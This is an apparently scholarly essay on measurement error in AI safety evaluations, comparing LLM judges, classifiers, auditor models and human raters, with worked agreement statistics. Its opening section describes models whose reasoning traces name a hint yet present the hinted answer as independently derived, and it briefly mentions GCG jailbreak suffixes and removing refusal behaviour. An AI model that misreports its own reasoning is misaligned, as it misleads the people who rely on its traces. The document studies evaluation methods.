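- A set of 38 text patterns, which looks for phrases such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
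- A pipeline that starts with the same patterns and sends whatever they miss to a panel of three LLMs found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which was meant to assess whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

The pipeline can only add to what the patterns catch, so part of this spread comes from its design. The difference between the pipeline and Sonnet is more informative, and the two ranked the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline with 98.9% but seventh under Sonnet with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third.

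Young argues that the patterns detect a mention of the hint, while Sonnet looks for signs that the model relied on it. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and says that it also arrives at B. The patterns count this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet doesn't, because the text presents the answer as the result of the model's own analysis.

For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, the pipeline found an acknowledgement that Sonnet rejected in 883 cases, and the reverse happened in only two. A judge that applied the same definition with a higher threshold would also produce this imbalance, just as GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o differed in only one direction in *MUSE*. But such a judge would be stricter everywhere, and Sonnet found more acknowledgements than the pipeline for metadata hints (69.9% against 60.4%) and for two of the 12 models. By measurement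 specialists' usual test, Young therefore seems right that the classifiers differ in what they count, and that no single adjustment for strictness would reconcile them.

 No average of the two would help either, because 76% would be the rate of neither mentions nor dependence.

Which definition is better depends on the purpose. A mention at least alerts a human reader to the hint, which favours the looser definition. But in every case in the data, the model switched to the hinted answer, so a trace that names the professor and then describes the answer as independently derived is often misleading, which favours the stricter definition. Young had no human labels to test either one against.

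Similar totals can also hide many disagreements about individual cases. For hints about how a grader would score the answer, the pipeline and Sonnet disagreed on 543 of 2,829 cases, but their totals were only 2.9 points apart because the disagreements ran in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

Vague definitions are common in safety testing. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the evaluator model.

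*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* shows where this causes the most trouble. Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe, whether it refused and whether it carried enough warnings. One group of 300 responses dealt with automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Another group of 56 dealt with violence and other overt harms. For the English responses, agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was:

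| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is the response helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Are there enough warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The judges agreed no better than chance on whether financial and similar advice was safe. Their labels matched about 74% of the time, but chance alone would produce about that much agreement because most labels were "safe". Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. Reading the responses more carefully wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because it is about policy. GPT-4o-Mini wrote every response in the study, so we can't tell from the data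 whether the disagreement would change a comparison between models.

Putting a precise definition of safety in the judge's prompt may not be enough to fix this problem. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that the judges rarely changed their verdicts when the prompt's definition of safety differed from the one they already applied. If that holds generally, deliberately changing the definition may have little effect, even though rewording a prompt can accidentally double the harm rate.

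### Levels, differences and the auditor

When judges differ mainly in severity, reporting differences between models removes much of the judge's effect on the results. Gautam and colleagues argue this about SimpleAudit, a tool they tried on Norwegian scenarios. Its scores depend on both the judge and the auditor model that plays the user.

Their main analysis covered six rated models: three sizes of Qwen3.5, each in a normal version and an abliterated one. The auditors and judges came from four sizes of the same family. Every combination ran ten times on eight scenarios, provided the auditor and judge were at least as large as the rated model. The researchers report each factor's influence as partial eta squared:

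$$\eta^2_p = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{residual}}}$$

Here $SS$ is a sum of squares, the amount of variation that a factor explains or that is left unexplained. The results were 0.52 for the rated model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. They add up to more than 1 (1.05) because each factor's denominator leaves out the other two factors. In terms of sums of squares, the judge explains about 30% as much variation as the rated model does, and roughly 12% of the total.

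When the analysis includes only the normal models, the judge's partial eta squared rises to 0.69 and the rated model's rises to 0.86. The judge still explains only 37% as much variation as the rated model. Most of the rise in the judge's figure comes from the residual shrinking relative to the other sources of variation.

The argument for using differences between models' scores rests on how the judges disagreed. The larger judges often gave different absolute scores, but these were usually only one step apart on a five-step severity scale, and the judges rarely disagreed about whether a failure was critical. Where that step is the same for every model, it reflects only how strict the judge is and cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's.

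The auditor's influence doesn't disappear in the same way, because a different auditor produces a different conversation. Stronger auditors lowered the normal models' scores. With GPT-5 as auditor, those scores bunched together near the bottom of the scale, which an evaluator could easily mistake for evidence that the models are equally unsafe.

I­t is less clear how much of the judge's influence really cancels.

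Gautam and colleagues say they did not measure interactions between judges and rated models, and their statistical model couldn't have, because it has no term for them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that two equally safe systems will generally get different scores if the judge's error rates differ between them.

Some of the judges clearly did more than shift all the scores up or down. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, gave a low severity or a pass to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 rated critical or high. The two largest Qwen judges did so about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 disagreed with itself in this way 4% of the time. A judge that overlooks severe failures improves the worst models' results the most, which narrows the gaps between models. The judges in the main analysis all came from one family, and judges from several companies would probably disagree more.

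The judge's influence also depends on what it is asked to score. Gautam and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that scores transcripts on 38 dimensions. On the "concerning" dimension, the rated model influenced scores more than the judge did in every analysis. On "admirable", the judge had more influence, with a partial eta squared of 0.26 compared with 0.20 for the rated model.

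### Why the shares differ

Zhang and Young did not split their variance into components, but they published enough rates to do it with the mean-square method from the previous section. The estimates can then stand side by side:

| Study | Total being divided | Share from judges or their prompts | Part that stays in a difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing | Error in one average over four models | 73% | Not estimated |
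| Zhang | Harmful-response rates of six models | 28% | 12% |
| Young | Acknowledgement rates of 12 models | 27% | 18% |
| Gautam and colleagues | Scores of six models in individual runs | About 12% | Not estimated |

Messing's figure is so much higher mainly because its total includes almost none of the real differences between models. Those differences are large, and the other three totals include them. In the previous section's invented study, the judges' share likewise rose from 15% of a single score's variance to 80% of the error in comparing systems.

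Zhang and Young find almost the same overall share, but it is made up differently. More than half of the prompt effect in Zhang's data is general strictness, which cancels when the same prompt scores both models. In Young's data, two thirds of the classifier effect is interaction with the model being scored, which does not cancel. This would be expected if Young's classifiers apply different definitions, since a model that often mentions hints without relying on them will score well under one definition and badly under another.

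The prompts' share also depends on the range of models. Without DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2, the two extremes in Zhang's data, it rises from 28% to 49%, because the four remaining models are closer together and the prompts are no less erratic than before. For differences between models, where general strictness drops out of the total, the share is 15% with all six models and 24% with the middle four, and any of these four figures could be defended.

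These variance shares describe a whole collection of scores. They don't measure how much of a particular safety effect comes from the raters, because such an effect is usually one gap between two models. A more direct approach is to calculate that gap under each judge or prompt and see how much it changes.

### Large gaps and close rankings

Three pairs from Zhang's data show what happens to gaps of different sizes across the 12 prompts:

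| Gap in harmful-response rate | Smallest | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 minus GPT-4.1 | 10.1 points | 21.8 points | 32.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 minus Kimi K2.5 | −0.6 points | 3.7 points | 6.6 points |
| GLM-5 minus Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.8 points | 1.9 points | 7.2 points |

DeepSeek looks worse than GPT-4.1 under every prompt, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the largest estimate is more than three times the smallest. The limits of the percentage scale explain only part of this variation. If the stricter prompt had kept the odds ratio between the two models constant, the gap would have grown from 10 percentage points to about 15, but it grew to 32.

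The two smaller gaps in harm rate change sign depending on the judge prompt. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often at least two prompts put a pair of models in opposite orders. This happened in 83.6% of resamples for GLM-5 and Sonnet, and in 67.9% for Kimi and Sonnet. These percentages overstate the instability, because a resample counts even if only one of the 12 prompts reverses the order. In the original data, Sonnet had a higher harm rate than Kimi under 11 of the 12 prompts, and Kimi's was 0.6 points higher under the other.

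Changing the judge has much less effect on other safety tests. *EmbodiSafety (2026)*, a benchmark of how well models recognise and respond to physical risks, rescored five models with Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in place of GPT-5. No score moved by more than 1.5 points, and the ranking changed only among three models that GPT-5 had scored within 1.9 points of each other. These judges had reference answers and fixed criteria for each field, which left them less to interpret than Zhang's judge had.

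In *Pander Score* (2026), which measures sycophancy, changing the judge likewise reordered only models that were statistically tied. Changing the judge had a larger effect in *VEILED-SH* (2026), which tests responses to indirect expressions of self-harm. Three judges scored the same responses against the same policies, and their rates differed by 0.5 to 7.8 points depending on the system and the user profile. One judge, MiniMax, ranked DeepSeek above Grok under several profiles.

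Wan and colleagues tested a large gap and a small one in the same experiment. They attacked Llama 2 and Llama 3 with two methods. One, GCG, adds a string of optimised text to the request, and the other removes the model's internal tendency to refuse. Eight evaluators, ranging from a list of refusal phrases to GPT-4o with detailed criteria, scored the same responses.

For the GCG attack, a human annotator counted successes in 4.2% of Llama 2's responses and 5.0% of Llama 3's, which is no real difference. Six evaluators put the models within one percentage point of each other. The HarmBench classifier found a higher success rate for Llama 2 (4.4%) than for Llama 3 (1.9%), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation tool found a higher rate for Llama 3 (7.7%) than for Llama 2 (3.5%), and that difference remained significant after correction.

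Both reversals have identifiable causes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the annotator had found for Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator considered harmless, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. It reads the response without the request, and apparently reacted to the subject. (The annotator was one of the researchers, working alone, so the human labels are a reference point and not the truth.)

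The comparison between the attacks depended much less on the choice of evaluator. With all eight, removing the tendency to refuse worked far better than GCG on both models. But the estimated advantage ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points, so researchers using one evaluator could be confident about which attack was stronger and still misjudge the size of its advantage by about 30 points.

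## How far do human raters disagree about safety, and is the disagreement error?

Evaluators usually check LLM judges against human labels, which works best if the humans agree. On safety questions they often disagree, even when they are specialists using the same rubric. How this affects a measured safety effect depends on why they disagree. If the cause is chance or carelessness, adding raters will average most of it out. If the raters have different ideas of what a safe response is, the average mixes several standards, and the effect may depend on how many raters of each kind the evaluator hired.

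### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, put 90 invented messages from people with mental health problems to GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored all 360 responses on eight factors without knowing which model had written what. Scores ran from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. The table gives each psychiatrist's mean, along with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in single ratings that comes from real differences between responses:

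| Factor | ICC | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
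| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

By convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and all eight are well below that. The psychiatrists' disagreement was among the highest on responses about suicide, where mistakes are most dangerous. Their ratings of those responses were on average 0.60 points from the panel's mean, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although they didn't agree well about ADHD either.

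Part of this disagreement is a difference in severity, with some raters giving higher scores overall than others. Rater A's overall mean was 0.55 points above Rater C's (Cohen's d = 1.25). This type of ICC counts such a difference as error, but it would cancel out when comparing models, since every psychiatrist scored all four. On boundaries, the published means and score counts suggest severity makes up more than half of the variance.

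The boundaries factor also had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203, which is worse than chance. Alpha can be negative when some raters are much harsher than others, even if they don't rank the responses in opposite orders. Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. The scores don't seem to fit that interpretation, because C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses and to 96% of the responses that A had given a 4, so C's score hardly depended on A's.

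C was the strictest of the three psychiatrists about disclaimers and empathy but the most lenient about harm, while B was the strictest about harm. Jafari and colleagues describe C as consistently demanding, partly because they read C's high scores on the two harm factors as finding more harm. But in their rubric, a 5 on those factors means no foreseeable harm and no likelihood of it. If 5 meant the most harm, all three psychiatrists would have thought the average response was close to lethal.

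Jafari and colleagues report how much the psychiatrists disagreed about each model, but not the mean score each psychiatrist gave it. Those means would show whether each psychiatrist would have found similar gaps between the four models, which is the important question for a safety effect. They have released the ratings, so other researchers can calculate the means.

The published figures are some evidence of a rater-by-model interaction on boundaries. Ratings of GPT-5 were on average 0.92 points from the panel's mean, compared with 0.76 for Grok-4, the next highest. If the raters differed only in severity, these distances would be about the same for every model. C gave a score other than 2 to only 28 responses, so C can't have found a gap of more than about 0.7 points between any two models, and the real gap is probably much smaller. A and B could have found much larger gaps.

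### Clinical standards or an unclear rubric?

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that they held different, legitimate clinical standards. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and failed a safe but cold response if it made the user close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised cultural context and that a chatbot has almost no information about the user's circumstances.

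The boundaries factor is the paper's best evidence that the raters disagreed because they applied different standards. Rater C gave high marks only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few did. Rater A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C's stricter standard explains C's many scores of 2, and this is easy to check by counting the reminders in the released responses.

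However, the rubric probably caused some of the disagreement, because two people with identical views about chatbots could have read it differently and given scores just as far apart. Its description of a 2 is "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", which joins two separate faults. A 4 requires both a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. No level describes a response that lacks a disclaimer, doesn't diagnose anything, and sensibly tells the user to see a doctor. C scored such responses on the missing disclaimer, which matches a 2, and A scored them on the recommendation of professional care, which matches a 4.

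The interviews explain other patterns less well. B's concern with engagement doesn't obviously explain why B gave the lowest scores on harm. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, which suggests that B was often scoring one overall impression twice. Psychologists call this a halo effect and normally treat it as error. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so the data can't show how often any of them would have given a different score on another day.

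### Do narrower questions produce agreement?

If vague rubrics cause the disagreement, narrower questions should reduce it. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) replaced scales with seven yes/no questions about responses to users with psychosis, such as whether the response validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two people answered all seven questions for 64 responses from four models. Their kappa (agreement corrected for chance) over these 448 judgments was 0.80, far higher than any agreement in the psychiatrists' data, even allowing for the different statistic.

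The two raters had no clinical training, although clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped to write the questions, so this isn't a comparison between two groups of clinicians. Reese and colleagues had tried the questions on three practice cases and rewritten any questions on which the raters agreed poorly, so the final wording was partly selected for high agreement. Two laypeople following instructions may also well agree more than two specialists with views of their own.

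Still, the wording probably explains a good part of the difference. In an earlier study that Reese and colleagues describe, researchers wrote a separate yes/no question for each test message, and agreement between the two human raters was 0.96. In Reese and colleagues' own study, the majority vote of three LLM judges matched the human consensus almost perfectly (0.97) on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, but agreement was only 0.34 on whether it "embellishes" a delusion, which is much harder to define.

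But yes/no questions don't by themselves ensure that raters agree. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, 186 physicians judged whether responses met specific criteria and split on 22.5% of cases, a kappa of only about 0.38. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians' general strictness explained just 2.4% of the variance in these labels, while the criterion being judged explained 15.8%.

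They attribute the other 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to inconsistency within each physician. That figure is too high because their model has no term for the case, so it also counts real differences between responses. Two physicians disagree about the same case roughly 22% of the time, which implies that disagreement makes up about 60% of the total variance. This is still a large share, and very little of it comes from some physicians being stricter overall than others.

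Missing information was one cause of disagreement. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation left out context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the conversation was clear but the medicine was unsettled, they split on 13.4%, almost the same as when nothing was uncertain. One of the psychiatrists similarly told Jafari and colleagues that raters have to imagine the user and may imagine different people. Filling in the missing facts would presumably reduce this kind of disagreement without changing anyone's values. However, Borgohain and Mariathas found that their uncertainty categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

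Narrow questions can also hide a disagreement about values, because whoever writes the questions settles it before the rating starts. Reese and colleagues mark a response down if it gives the user any actionable advice beyond a referral or asks further questions about the user's beliefs. The psychiatrists' rubric, which covered psychosis among other conditions, awards points for specific, feasible steps and for clarifying questions. So a response that asks a delusional user questions and suggests practical steps could lose points in the first study and gain them in the second for the same behaviour. Even if the raters within each study agreed perfectly, the two studies could favour different models.

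### What a hundred raters show

Three psychiatrists are too few to show whether a difference in ratings reflects a type of rater or just one individual. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, in *DICES Dataset* (2023), collected a much larger set of ratings for this purpose. In the more balanced of its two parts, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Aroyo and colleagues recruited people across age, racial and ethnic groups, and they deliberately call the differences between raters diversity instead of bias.

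Even so, they treated some of the disagreement as error. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These checks are sensible, but Rater C nearly failed the second one on boundaries and had a reason for scoring that way. You can't always tell from a pattern of scores whether a rater is inattentive or applying a standard that almost nothing meets.

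The remaining 104 raters produced 36,400 ratings. A many-facet Rasch analysis that included the raters' background and the topic found these rates of flagging a conversation as unsafe:

| Raters | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 21 | 39.1% |
| Black, Latino and multiracial | 58 | 33.9% |
| White | 25 | 28.7% |

Replacing an all-white panel with an all-Asian one would therefore have raised the chatbot's measured harmful-response rate by about ten percentage points. But the groups are small and the estimate is imprecise. On the analysis's baseline topic, white raters' odds of flagging a conversation could be anywhere from 12% to 86% below Asian raters' odds. Differences by age and gender were small.

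The gaps also seemed to vary by topic. For example, White raters came closer to Asian raters on health conversations, although that result could easily be chance. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), which analyzed 1,340 conversations with 60 to 104 raters each, likewise reports strong effects of race in combination with gender and with the severity of the content. A single correction for each racial group would therefore miss some of this variation.

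If disagreement is mostly noise, reliability should climb quickly as a team grows. In the Rasch analysis's simulation, teams of three had a mean reliability of 62%, teams of six 66% and teams of ten 70%. With independent errors, a conventional reliability of 0.62 for three raters would rise to about 0.85 for ten. The smaller rise in the simulation may not count against the noise view, because the simulation drew on majority votes and agreement between pairs of raters, which needn't grow in the same way. More diverse teams also did better, but they tended to be larger, so diversity may not have been the cause.

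Group averages don't explain *why* raters disagree. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for reasons by fitting a set of if-then rules to each DICES rater's labels and comparing them with rules fitted to an expert's labels. They found three main patterns:

- Some raters flagged conversations in which the user said something harmful and the chatbot responded safely. The task was to rate the chatbot's response, so this is a plain mistake.
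- Others flagged responses that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The instructions didn't settle whether that was acceptable.
- Others objected when the chatbot asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which the instructions also left open.

The data included the 19 raters Aroyo and colleagues had dropped, so the first pattern may be less common among careful raters. It still matters because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that many raters share. If a fifth of a panel misreads the task in the same way, about a fifth of a panel ten times the size will too.

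Oesterling and colleagues also found disagreements between groups that look more like differences in values. When a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied warmly before changing the subject, millennials tended to call this unsafe and older raters tended to accept it. This is one conversation, selected by rules fitted to only 350 conversations, so it illustrates the possibility more than it establishes a difference between generations. Adding a line to the instructions about correcting false claims could turn even this into a question of wording, but whoever wrote that line would then face the same disagreement.

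### One effect size or several?

The usual practice of averaging scores or taking a majority vote treats disagreement as noise around a correct answer. If that is right, a safety effect has one true value, and more raters give a more precise estimate of it. Much of the evidence fits this view. Raters misread tasks, guess at missing context and let one impression influence several scores. They are probably inconsistent with themselves too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time.

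Jafari and colleagues hold the opposite view, that the disagreement is principled and an average "may not reflect any grounded clinical framework at all". The boundaries scores support them, since raters A and C gave coherent reasons for scoring the same responses nearly two points apart. But their claim that better calibration couldn't resolve the disagreement goes beyond their evidence. They didn't try a rubric that separates a disclaimer from a referral, and they have no repeat ratings. A fair test would have the same raters score the same responses twice under clearer instructions. If the raters still disagreed, and their disagreement matched standards they had declared beforehand, it would be hard to call it noise.

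Even principled disagreement doesn't necessarily change a safety effect, because a standard that is equally strict on every model is just another form of severity. The trouble comes when models do well by different standards. Suppose model P often reminds users that it is an AI, while model Q rarely does but nearly always refers them to professional help. With invented numbers, the shares of acceptable responses might be:

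| Who rates | Model P | Model Q | Gap (Q minus P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who require a referral | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Raters who require a disclaimer | 54% | 12% | −42 points |
| One rater of each kind, averaged | 57% | 51% | −6 points |
| Two who require a referral, one who requires a disclaimer | 58% | 64% | 6 points |

Changing one member of the panel reverses the result from 6 points to −6, and neither figure is close to what any of the raters found. Hiring a hundred raters in the same proportions would only make the 6-point estimate more precise. In this case the evaluator should report two effects, 30 points by one standard and −42 by the other.

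An average can still be useful even if it matches no individual's standard. Someone who wants to know what share of a country's adults would find a response unsafe needs an average over those adults, and their differences in values are part of the answer. The evaluator then has to say which population the raters represent. The DICES panel doesn't represent the American public without reweighting, because Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers from each racial and ethnic group. Majority votes can also overrule particular groups. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups each considered some conversations unsafe that the majority had passed. They suggest adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's, so that a response counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This protects minorities, but it can only raise a model's harmful-response rate, and adopting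 it is also a choice of standard.

We don't yet know how often real comparisons behave like P and Q. DICES has many raters but only one chatbot, so it can show that groups differ in how much harm they see, but not whether they would find different gaps between models. Jafari and colleagues have four models but only one psychiatrist for each standard. The topic effects make it plausible that groups would find different gaps. If one group is stricter about politics and another about health, the gap between two models that fail on different topics will depend on which group rates them.

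Evaluators could reasonably calculate the gap separately for each standard or group and report one number only if the gaps are similar. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical framework before rating, which would let evaluators define the groups in advance instead of inferring them from the scores. Each framework would need at least two raters, because with only one, as in their study, a gap that seems to come from the framework might come from the individual psychiatrist.

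## What do kappa and the intraclass correlation say about an effect?

Safety papers usually report rater agreement as a single number, which is kappa if the raters chose labels or an intraclass correlation (ICC) if they gave scores. A high value doesn't show that the results don't depend on who did the rating, because both statistics describe agreement about individual responses, while a safety effect is a difference between averages over many responses. Raters can therefore find different effects despite high agreement, or the same effect despite low agreement.

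### Kappa when harm is rare

Two raters will sometimes give the same label by luck. Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own flagging rate but chose independently of the other.

Suppose two judges label 1,000 responses. Both call 920 of them safe and both call 20 unsafe. Judge 1 alone flags another 30, and Judge 2 alone flags a different 30. They agree on 94% of the responses. Each judge flags 5%, so two judges flagging independently at that rate would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.37.

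Now suppose the judges split on 60 responses as before, but both call 470 safe and both call 470 unsafe. Agreement is still 94%, but chance alone would produce only 50%, so kappa is 0.88. In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to the paradox that raters can agree almost all the time and still get a low kappa. This happens constantly in safety tests because most responses from a modern model are harmless.

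### Is the low figure misleading?

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argued that kappa can be too low when raters agree often. Suppose two judges each label 97% of harmful responses and 97% of harmless ones correctly, and their errors are independent. Gwet's equations show that they agree 94% of the time however common harm is. Their kappa is 0.88 if half the responses are harmful and 0.37 if only 2% are. In the second case, their labels would closely resemble the first example, with about 20 joint flags and 58 splits per 1,000 responses. The judges are equally accurate in both cases, so it seems unfair to give them such different kappas.

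However, accurate judges can produce unreliable flags. When 2% of responses are harmful, each of these judges flags about 49 in every 1,000, of which only 19 are truly harmful, so the measured harmful-response rate is nearly 5% instead of 2%. In the first example, the judges agreed on only 20 of the 80 responses that either of them flagged. A kappa of 0.37 is a reasonable warning about flags like these, even though the judges would do well on a more balanced set.

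Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, related kappa to how much misclassification shrinks an odds ratio in epidemiology. They concluded that researchers should test reliability in a population where the condition is about as common as in the intended use. A safety judge's kappa on a validation set with 50% harmful responses is therefore weak evidence of the judge's reliability on a benchmark with 2%.

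Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but estimates luck differently. Gwet assumes that raters know the answer in easy cases and guess only in hard ones, where they match half the time. If $\pi$ is the average of the two flagging rates, Gwet estimates the share of guessed cases as $4\pi(1-\pi)$. Half of that is the chance agreement:

$$AC_1 = \frac{p_o - 2\pi(1-\pi)}{1 - 2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

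In the example with 5% flagging rates, chance agreement under AC1 is only 9.5%, and the coefficient is 0.93. Gwet's handbook chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* defends this approach on the grounds that kappa calculates chance agreement as if raters labelled every item independently, when two competent raters looking at the same clear-cut case are not independent.

That criticism of kappa is fair, but AC1 has a worse problem when harm is rare. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is the probability that two independent raters with the same flagging rate would *disagree*. So for a given level of agreement, AC1 rises as the labels become more lopsided. Two judges who each flagged a random 5% of responses would have a kappa of zero and an AC1 of 0.90. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters who each call 90% of cases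 positive, and whose positives overlap as little as those rates allow, have an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

Gwet also claimed that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet measured the bias against a "true" value defined within AC1's own framework, so AC1 was bound to appear less biased. They leave open whether AC1 has some separate use.

In Gwet's opening example, two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this absurd, and his own coefficient, AC1, is 0.94 for the same data. But the raters gave the rarer label only seven times in total, and they never both gave it to the same person. If that label were "harmful", there would be no evidence that they could recognise the same harm.

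Two other statistics often appear in this debate. Ted Byrt, Janet Bishop and John Carlin proposed a prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) in 1993. It sets chance agreement at 50% for two labels, which gives $2p_o - 1$, or 0.88 in the example. This only rescales the 94% agreement, so it adds no information. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, here 1 − 0.06/0.095, or 0.37. Alpha can handle missing ratings, more than two raters and graded scales, but with two raters and plain labels it is nearly identical to Scott's pi, and rare harm affects it in the same way.

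Rare harm also makes kappa imprecise, as Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*. For 1,000 responses, the standard-error formula in the online guide *Kappa Variations* gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.52 for the kappa of 0.37, and 0.85 to 0.91 for the balanced set. Neither interval includes the uncertainty from the choice of raters, an omission Gwet criticises in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008).

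### Sixty disagreements in one direction

So far, half of the splits have gone each way. Suppose that Judge 1 flags all 60 of the disputed responses and Judge 2 flags none of them:

| | Splits go both ways | Splits go one way |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 920 | 920 |
| Both say unsafe | 20 | 20 |
| Only Judge 1 says unsafe | 30 | 60 |
| Only Judge 2 says unsafe | 30 | 0 |
| Harm rate from Judge 1 | 5% | 8% |
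| Harm rate from Judge 2 | 5% | 2% |
| Agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| AC1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PABAK | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Judge 1 now finds four times as much harm as Judge 2, but none of the agreement statistics gets worse and kappa improves slightly. Byrt and colleagues' analysis explains why. They define a bias index, $BI$, as the difference between the two raters' flagging rates, and a prevalence index, $PI$, as the difference between the shares that both call safe and both call unsafe. Kappa is then

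$$\kappa = \frac{\text{PABAK} - PI^2 + BI^2}{1 - PI^2 + BI^2}$$

In both columns PABAK is 0.88 and $PI$ is 0.90. The bias index goes from 0 to 0.06, and because its square appears in both the numerator and the denominator, a larger bias *raises* kappa. Raters with different flagging rates would agree less often by chance, so the same 94% agreement is further above chance.

Two judges can have a high kappa and still report different harm rates. If they agree that 470 of 1,000 responses are safe and 470 are unsafe, and only Judge 1 flags the remaining 60 as unsafe, kappa is 0.88, but the harm rate is 53% for Judge 1 and 47% for Judge 2. An evaluator can easily spot this difference by printing each rater's flagging rate next to kappa.

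Even when the judges' overall rates match, they may not find the same difference between two models. For example, the responses in the left-hand column, where both judges flag 5%, could come half from model A and half from model B. The joint flags could be divided equally between the models, with all 30 of Judge 1's solo flags on A and all 30 of Judge 2's on B. Judge 1 would then report harm rates of 8% for A and 2% for B, and Judge 2 would report the reverse. They would disagree about which model is safer, but kappa would still be 0.37. Calculating kappa separately for each model wouldn't reveal the disagreement, because it would be 0.38 for both.

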